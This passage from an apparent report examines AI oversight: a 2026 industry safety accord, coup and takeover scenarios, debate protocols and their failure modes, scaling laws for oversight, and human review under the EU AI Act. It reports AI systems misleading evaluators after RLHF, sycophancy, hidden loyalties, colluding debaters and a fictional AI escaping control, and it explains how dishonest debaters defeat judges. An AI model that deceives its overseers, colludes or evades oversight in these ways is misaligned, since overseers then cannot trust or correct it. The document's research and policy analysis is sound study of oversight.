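Both companies had also made a promise to the US government in a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board.

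Under the accord, an outside auditor reports to an independent committee. Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said this committee is each company's board of directors. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not say what they would be.

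How much a board can do with an audit depends on who controls the board. At Anthropic, trustees who own no stock elect most of the directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would receive a critical report. The same accord therefore provides a moderately independent check at Anthropic and hardly any at Meta. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. By the start of October he had not said who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

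### When the committee is in full control

The overseers discussed so far may be too weak. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, also describes the danger of overseers with too much power. In the story, evidence emerges in autumn 2027 that the leading company's newest AI is working towards its own ends. A small committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, they keep using it because they fear that China will overtake them, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they shut it down and build successors whose reasoning people can read, ending with a superintelligent system that does what the committee wants.

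The scenario's second ending is not a recommendation. Its committee has solved alignment in Korinek and Balwit's direct sense, since the system obeys its operators, and a few people whom no electorate chose for that role can now decide what happens to everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse their orders, but obedient AI systems could replace those people. OpenAI's staff overruled its board in 2023 by threatening to quit, but a company whose AI did all the research would have little reason to fear such a threat.

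One member of a committee might also cheat the others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, warns that someone with enough access could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build. Embedded assessors would be well placed to look for this if they could examine training data and internal models.

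In November 2026, Forethought put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Nobody can check such a number against past cases. For this to happen, AI would have to become powerful enough to replace the people rulers rely on, it would have to obey a small group rather than pursue its own aims, and nobody else could have systems strong enough to resist. If each step had a 61% chance given the ones before it, the combined chance would be roughly 23%. Someone who gave the last step only a 20% chance, because rival companies and countries stay close behind, would arrive at about 7%, which is still high for an outcome that might be permanent.

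### Who appointed them

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, the trustees choose their successors, and AI companies choose their own outside assessors. A farmer in Kenya whose living depends on what these systems do has no vote at any stage and no one to appeal to, though she would at least have a chance of a seat if overseers were chosen by lottery.

The companies can reply that the work needs rare skills, that decisions may be needed within days, and that the evidence includes secrets that would help an attacker or a competitor. These points are true and make a good case for METR, whose researchers only have to find out what is happening and report it honestly. People can judge them by whether their findings hold up.

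The need for skill, speed and secrecy is a weaker defence of trustees and directors, who may have to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. It explains why a small group of experts should see the evidence, but not why the company should pick the group. Bank supervisors are experts who handle secrets and can act quickly, yet a public authority appoints them. But a government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race may prefer overseers who seldom refuse anything. A private company's trustees can resist such a government for a while, but they would find it much harder to resist the founders and investors together, who may be able to rewrite the Trust.

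## Debate: letting a weaker judge decide between stronger systems

A trustee, an embedded assessor and a citizen chosen by lot could all face work from an AI system that is too difficult for them to check. Debate is meant to help them by having a second system argue against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue for competing answers while a person decides which has won. All three then worked at OpenAI, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) calls debate the most widely known method of scalable oversight, and researchers have worked out its theory in unusual detail.

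### One line of argument

Both systems answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks whichever gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, but Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After each statement, the judge might have wrongly thought the matter settled. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

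By then the judge has heard only one line of argument, and nothing about Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. But if both sides chose their best points, that line is evidence about everything they left out. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game, even if the amateur can't evaluate any of the moves.

Developers could use debate to check a particular answer or to train a model. In training, one model can play both sides, and over many debates it should learn that false answers lose. People could not judge enough debates for this, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts. Once trained, the debating model can answer questions without a debate, so the people who rely on it may never see one.

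### The grid plan in sixteen rounds

Suppose the 40,000-page grid plan concludes that the northern lines will hold on the coldest night of the year. Each page's calculations start from the figures on the page before. System A defends the conclusion and system B says it is wrong.

A must state the figures as they stood at page 20,000. B must then either dispute them, which places the error in the first half of the plan, or accept them, which places it in the second. If B accepts them, A states the figures at page 30,000, and B chooses again. Each round halves the disputed section, and 16 rounds are enough to reach a single page, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536, which is more than the number of pages in the plan. The two systems now agree on the figures at the top of that page but disagree about those at the bottom, and an engineer can do the calculation. At ten minutes a round, the debate takes less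 than three hours, whereas reading the plan takes 1,333 hours.

This could also catch the mismatch between pages 3,100 and 31,000, provided the figures A states at each halfway point include everything later pages depend on. Those figures would then include the disconnection settings from page 3,100 when the debate reached page 31,000, where the plan uses different settings. B could also show the judge the two pages side by side.

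A debate can bring out details that the author of a summary would leave out as too small to mention, because each debater gains by raising anything the judge would hold against the other side. But if the debaters are copies of one model, they may miss the same things, and then neither will raise them.

### What the theorem promises

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

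On its own, H can settle only questions that it can answer quickly. If a system hands it a proof, it can also settle questions whose proofs it can check quickly, a class known as NP. An opponent who can object to the proof extends its reach further, and so does every reply to an objection. After many turns, the first debater has a winning case for question *q* if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = true

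In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), there is an answer x₂, and so on, until H accepts the case. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, H can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Searching every possible game might take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer only has to remember one game at a time. Computer scientists expect PSPACE to contain problems far harder than a polynomial-time judge could solve alone, though nobody has proved it.

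The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Halving also works only for calculations that don't involve chance. A forecast for the power grid depends on random weather, and a dishonest debater could pick slightly unlikely weather on every page. Each page would look plausible, but the final result would be very improbable.

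In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that allow for chance and let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. For the grid plan, that would mean a full justification of every page, many times longer than the plan.

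The 2018 paper included one small experiment, which used no language. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of it. When the pixels were random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the classifier chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. In those debates, the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

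### A flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers found ways to counter a series of tricks, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. But a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

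For example, a dishonest debater can win by claiming that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large secret primes. If the number has about 600 digits, a fast test shows that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater splits the claim into two parts, that the number has no factors below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one part is false but can't tell which, and has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen part in the same way, and this repeats until the judge checks one small range of numbers, almost certainly finds no factor there, and awards the debate to the dishonest debater.

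If a judge rejects any argument that the other side insists contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat a long, sound argument by claiming it has one. Whether a complicated argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater who trusts it, one who doesn't, and steps that look fine when checked.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument that people could follow step by step, however long the argument was. They later called that hope "overly optimistic". They thought a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive several. If one page of the grid plan is wrong and neither side knows which, a debate that ends on a single page has about one chance in 40,000 of ending on that page.

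They also thought this was partly due to how experts think. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems. To persuade a layperson, she has to build a much longer argument from simpler steps, and her experience may not help her find a mistake in one of those steps.

### Rewarding an honest doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. It works like this:

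1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves to that claim, which Alice breaks down in turn.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she predicted the wrong direction. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

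Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error will be about one percentage point. Alice can gain very little, because to win she would have to know where Bob was badly wrong. Like Bob, a programmer reviewing a large, tangled piece of code may not find the bug, but she can decline to vouch for the code until someone shows her more tests.

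Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest strategy, an estimator with only moderately more computing power can produce probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. A dishonest prover then scores close to zero on average, while an honest one can guarantee a positive score.

The honest prover's guarantee holds only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of their parts. If 40 of 60 trials found that a drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so a little doubt about each trial hardly matters. But small doubts add up when every step of an argument must hold. With 50 independent steps, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. Bob can therefore defeat a correct argument of this kind by doubting every step slightly. The protocol then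 rejects a true conclusion, which is safe but unhelpful.

The calculation in the grid plan is such a chain. To get it past Bob, Alice would need separate lines of evidence, perhaps several simulations built differently and a trial on part of the network.

Alice must also know the answer to every claim she makes, and Bob must be about as capable as she is, so the protocol can't use a trusted weak model to question a much stronger one. The bound on Bob's computation rises steeply with the number of parts. It includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* parts, which is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

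In the first version of the proof, the definition of stability didn't support the main theorem. Three of the present authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition. A subtle flaw can evidently get past specialists even when nobody is trying to hide it.

Barnes raised a different objection in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's shorter account of the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She admired the mathematics but thought it should barely change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. She pointed out that anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every suspicious argument, and that the hard part is recognising the good ones. She did not think the protocol could do that for her original examples. Irving agreed that researchers still had to find out how often real questions have stable arguments.

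### Judges who hadn't read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) produced the first good evidence that debate helps human judges, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The software verified the quotations.

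The baseline, called consultancy, had the judge question a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is a stark version of relying on an AI adviser that may be wrong. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

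The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so adding an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 was worse than the human experts at misleading judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

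These results suggest that debate becomes more useful as the experts become more skilled, because better liars do more damage when nobody contradicts them. In nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. A stronger honest debater might have used it, but a stronger dishonest debater might also have found better lies. The judges were also overconfident after debates, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

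Two larger experiments followed in 2024. In one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar reading questions. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

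In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks the results were mixed.

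That matters because a superintelligence would reason better than its judge, as well as having read things the judge hasn't. Irving and colleagues had suggested hiding information from the judge as a practical substitute for a real difference in ability, since no available system was more capable than people at most tasks. But while a judge can check a quotation from a story she hasn't read, she may have no comparable way to check an idea she can't understand.

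### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

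Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A side rated 200 points higher wins about 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time.

The researchers had language models play four games, in each of which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent it. Every model got one rating for each role. The researchers then plotted these against its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A general gap of 400 points doesn't always make the overseer lose 91% of the time, because a game can favour one role. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed at that gap:

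| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

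These figures already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In such a chain, people trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. If an overseer beats opponents of its own general ability 91% of the time and opponents 400 points stronger 50% of the time, then covering the 400-point gap in a single step succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, 200 points up, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers the total to 56%, because the risk of failure at the extra step outweighs the benefit of making each step smaller.

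If the game is harder for overseers, a chain lowers the chance of success. An overseer that wins only half its games against equals has a 9% chance of overseeing successfully across the 400-point gap in one step, but a 6% chance in two. Chains therefore help most where oversight is already fairly easy.

The risk also returns with every new generation of models. If the chance of failure is 10% each time, the chance that humans are still in control falls below half by the seventh generation. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American regulators want damage to a nuclear reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

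The estimates are rough. The models date from early 2025 or before, and their general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the researchers never observed a 400-point gap. The models were also following instructions to play a villain, which is different from having hostile aims. More encouragingly for debate, on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. If that pattern continued, it would make sense to use the most capable trusted model as the judge.

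### Tests in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate, using reading questions from the same collection as the New York experiment. They describe this as the first attempt to train models this way from start to finish. The training hardly worked. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's score stayed mostly at or below zero, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

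Guan and Hou think the theory's incentives are hard to turn into something a model can learn with current training methods, but they don't think the result refutes the theory. Their models had between one and eight billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and 120 rounds of training took four days for the largest. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to get working, but it is weak evidence of how a leading model would do.

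Irving and colleagues worried from the start that human judges might go on believing whatever they already believed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debates in which one set of instructions fixes the evidence and conclusion of each turn, and another changes only how the debater presents them. This separates the effect of presentation from the effect of the facts, which matters because theorems about optimal play don't help if the judge's verdict depends on style. As the title indicates, the paper's conclusion is unfavourable to debate.

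### Training a model to sound right

Most chatbots learn partly from human approval. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Michael and colleagues warn that if people can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* describes this, in Yudkowsky's terms, as training a model on its supervisor's superficial volition instead of her extrapolated volition.

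Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this happening in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers from before and after RLHF were correct. After the training, people approved more of the model's answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Without being asked to deceive anyone, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run.

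A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether persuasive models are more convincing when they argue for the truth. When people were unsure of an answer, models that argued for a falsehood were just as convincing. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. Someone judging the grid plan would be unsure about nearly all of it, as people were in the cases where truth gave models no advantage.

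The people in that study faced one persuader with nobody to contradict it. Debate adds an opponent, but it still rewards systems for convincing a judge, and Irving and colleagues admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They argued that each debater faces an equally convincing opponent that is rewarded for exposing its tricks. This defence fails if two copies of a model learn to cooperate, for instance by not mentioning a kind of error that both make. A judge who sees only the debate would have no sign of it.

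### What AI companies use instead

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no leading company is known to use such protocols in production. The claim appears in their review of earlier research and isn't based on a survey of the companies, which publish little about how they train their models. The companies do use one AI to check another, but without the rules of debate. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff have "no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. This saves staff reading time, but the copy doing the reading may get no reward for finding faults in the other's work.

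*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what else developers would need before relying on debate: assurance that a model explores enough strategies during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human judges. With all of these, and with training that continues while people use the system, the team expects debate to be sufficient in low-stakes settings. These are settings where no single mistake does much harm, so they don't include running a continent's power supply.

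Mathematicians can sometimes avoid the problem by having a computer check every step of a proof. This is rarely possible for an engineering plan, because many of its steps are judgments about demand, cost and weather.

### When no page is wrong

Suppose B objects that the grid plan cuts off three valleys on the coldest nights, and A agrees that it does. They can still dispute how many people live there, how cold their houses would get and what it would cost to keep the lines running. A person could check the last step in each of those disputes. But the two systems might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether cheaper power for a continent is worth cutting off the valleys on those nights. Dividing the argument into smaller parts will not then expose a mistake for the person to find.

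The verdict now depends on the judge's values. If the debate is part of training, the model learns those values, so a different judge would have produced a different model. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges when a single judge might be biased. When the judges are checking a sum on a single page, the vote works much as Condorcet's theorem predicts, as long as their mistakes are independent. On the question of the valleys, the vote only shows what is preferred by most of the judges, few of whom are likely to live there.

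Irving and colleagues thought that even someone convinced that debate worked on simple pictures could reasonably doubt that it could handle complex moral questions. They wondered whether an argument could move judges away from a mistaken moral feeling, and proposed testing whether longer debates reduce known biases. Such a test needs questions on which everyone already agrees what counts as a bias, and people lack that agreement in the hardest disputes about values.

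Engineers could judge disputes of fact and a citizens' assembly could judge disputes of value, but someone would still have to classify each dispute and word the question. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might lead a judge to accept a framing that works against the judge's own interests. If the question is whether the plan provides reliable power at the lowest cost, A can win without lying, even though the valleys would lose their electricity.

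## Human reviewers of automated decisions: the EU rule and the experiments

Many people already check the work of a single AI system, though few have judged a debate between AI systems. Recruiters accept or reject a program's ranking of job applicants, and radiologists confirm or correct a program's reading of a scan. The European Union has written this kind of check into law, and researchers have tested how well people do it. The researchers usually know the right answers in advance, so they can count how many mistakes a reviewer catches and how many the reviewer adds.

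### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

The text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

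- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law therefore covers information, power and much of competence among the four conditions of real oversight. It sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a source of evidence independent of the system.

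Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. But a lookalike who fools one person will often fool the other. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone being detained.

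None of this applies yet, because in summer 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start that August. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

The Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the law should regulate that risk directly instead of only requiring makers to enable awareness of it. An inspector can check that a manual contains a warning but can hardly check whether a tired reviewer has it in mind.

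The Act fits autonomous systems even less well. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight rules written for tools are poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and that the Act does not necessarily class these agents as high-risk. A system that controls a power grid's safety equipment would probably count as high-risk, but one that only writes a 40,000-page plan for the grid might not.

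### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

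Training in how AI works doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given a version without them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse.

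The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found something different when it studied discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

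About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate. Article 14 requires similar awareness, yet people followed the generic AI just as often as the fair one. The professionals who worked alone favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men.

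The participants did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Both can weaken oversight in the same office, because a reviewer can accept a bad recommendation and later reject a good one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

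Human reviewers can appear to do better in ordinary use than in the experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without preparation by a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the study included no planted errors to test whether the physicians would find them.

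### What improved reviewers' decisions

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. To better warn one group about errors, they also showed it how accurate ChatGPT usually was, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

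The researchers produced the traffic light by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians therefore did better partly because other AI systems could judge the first system's work, which the grid panel could not assume would be possible.

A system can also explain its output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit.

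Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians notice errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the full reasoning or only the answer. With the ranked list, they accepted the model's first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the radiologists' improvement probably came from better advice. When all versions of the AI were right, or all were wrong, the step-by-step format made no significant difference.

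Better displays can mislead reviewers about their own performance. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface set out an AI agent's assumptions and its task requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A system can also withhold predictions when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this protected clinicians from some bad advice but also made them miss more conditions.

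The most encouraging result comes from child protection in the United States, where social workers have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in one county, where teams of about five people made these decisions. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for how likely the child was to enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among those children, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

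The workers did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. They knew what the caller had just reported, information the algorithm lacked, and their notes suggest that the score prompted them to consider what had changed in a family with a known history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither lawful nor practical.

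The radiologists and the AI had much the same evidence, whereas each social worker brought something the algorithm lacked. Overseers of a superintelligence would have few advantages of this kind, but they might still have one on questions of value. People in the three valleys know what a night without heating is like for them, and a planner may have given that too little weight.

### The reviewer as a shield

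Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. It concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that requiring them to try can make things worse. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicted reoffending, although its maker kept its workings secret. The court stressed that judges could disregard the program's score.

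The arrangement also shifts blame to the reviewer. A caseworker who has 90 seconds to approve a benefit cut is officially responsible if it is wrong, though somebody else bought the software and set her quota. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. An oversight body could likewise take the blame for a superintelligence's owners by signing off on plans that none of its members understood.

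Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve those justifications before the agency could use the algorithm.

Supporters of human review reply that Article 14 treats oversight as one protection among several, aimed especially at risks that remain after a maker has met the Act's other requirements. Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and they propose dividing the work into layers. One person would correct individual outputs. Others would watch the results over weeks, because a bias too slight to notice in one file might be obvious across 10,000, and they could have the system redesigned. Compliance officers would enforce the law.

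Other proposals focus on the reviewer's working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that reviewers should know they may override the system and train on cases where it is wrong, and that their careers should not suffer if they slow things down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers before they tire, adding pauses at important points, and preserving the skills they need to judge the work.

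These changes would probably help the caseworker who has 90 seconds. But they don't refute Green, because he asks for evidence from a working institution before an agency relies on its reviewers, and hardly anyone has tested the changes together in one. If an agency drops human review altogether, though, someone who has lost a benefit may have nobody to appeal to.

### How accuracy makes review harder

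Reviewers have most to do when a system is mediocre. Suppose one catches 80% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. Over 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, the results would be:

| Share of the system's decisions that are wrong | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 350 fewer mistakes |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 415 more mistakes |
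| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | about 492 more mistakes |

This reviewer introduces more errors than they correct when the system is wrong less than about 5.9% of the time. To break even with a system that is wrong 1% of the time, they could override only about 0.8% of its correct decisions.

American bail decisions fit this pattern. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so good reviewers exist, but an institution would have to identify them.

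*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The second finding is discouraging for plans to add human judgement to a system whose judgement is already better.

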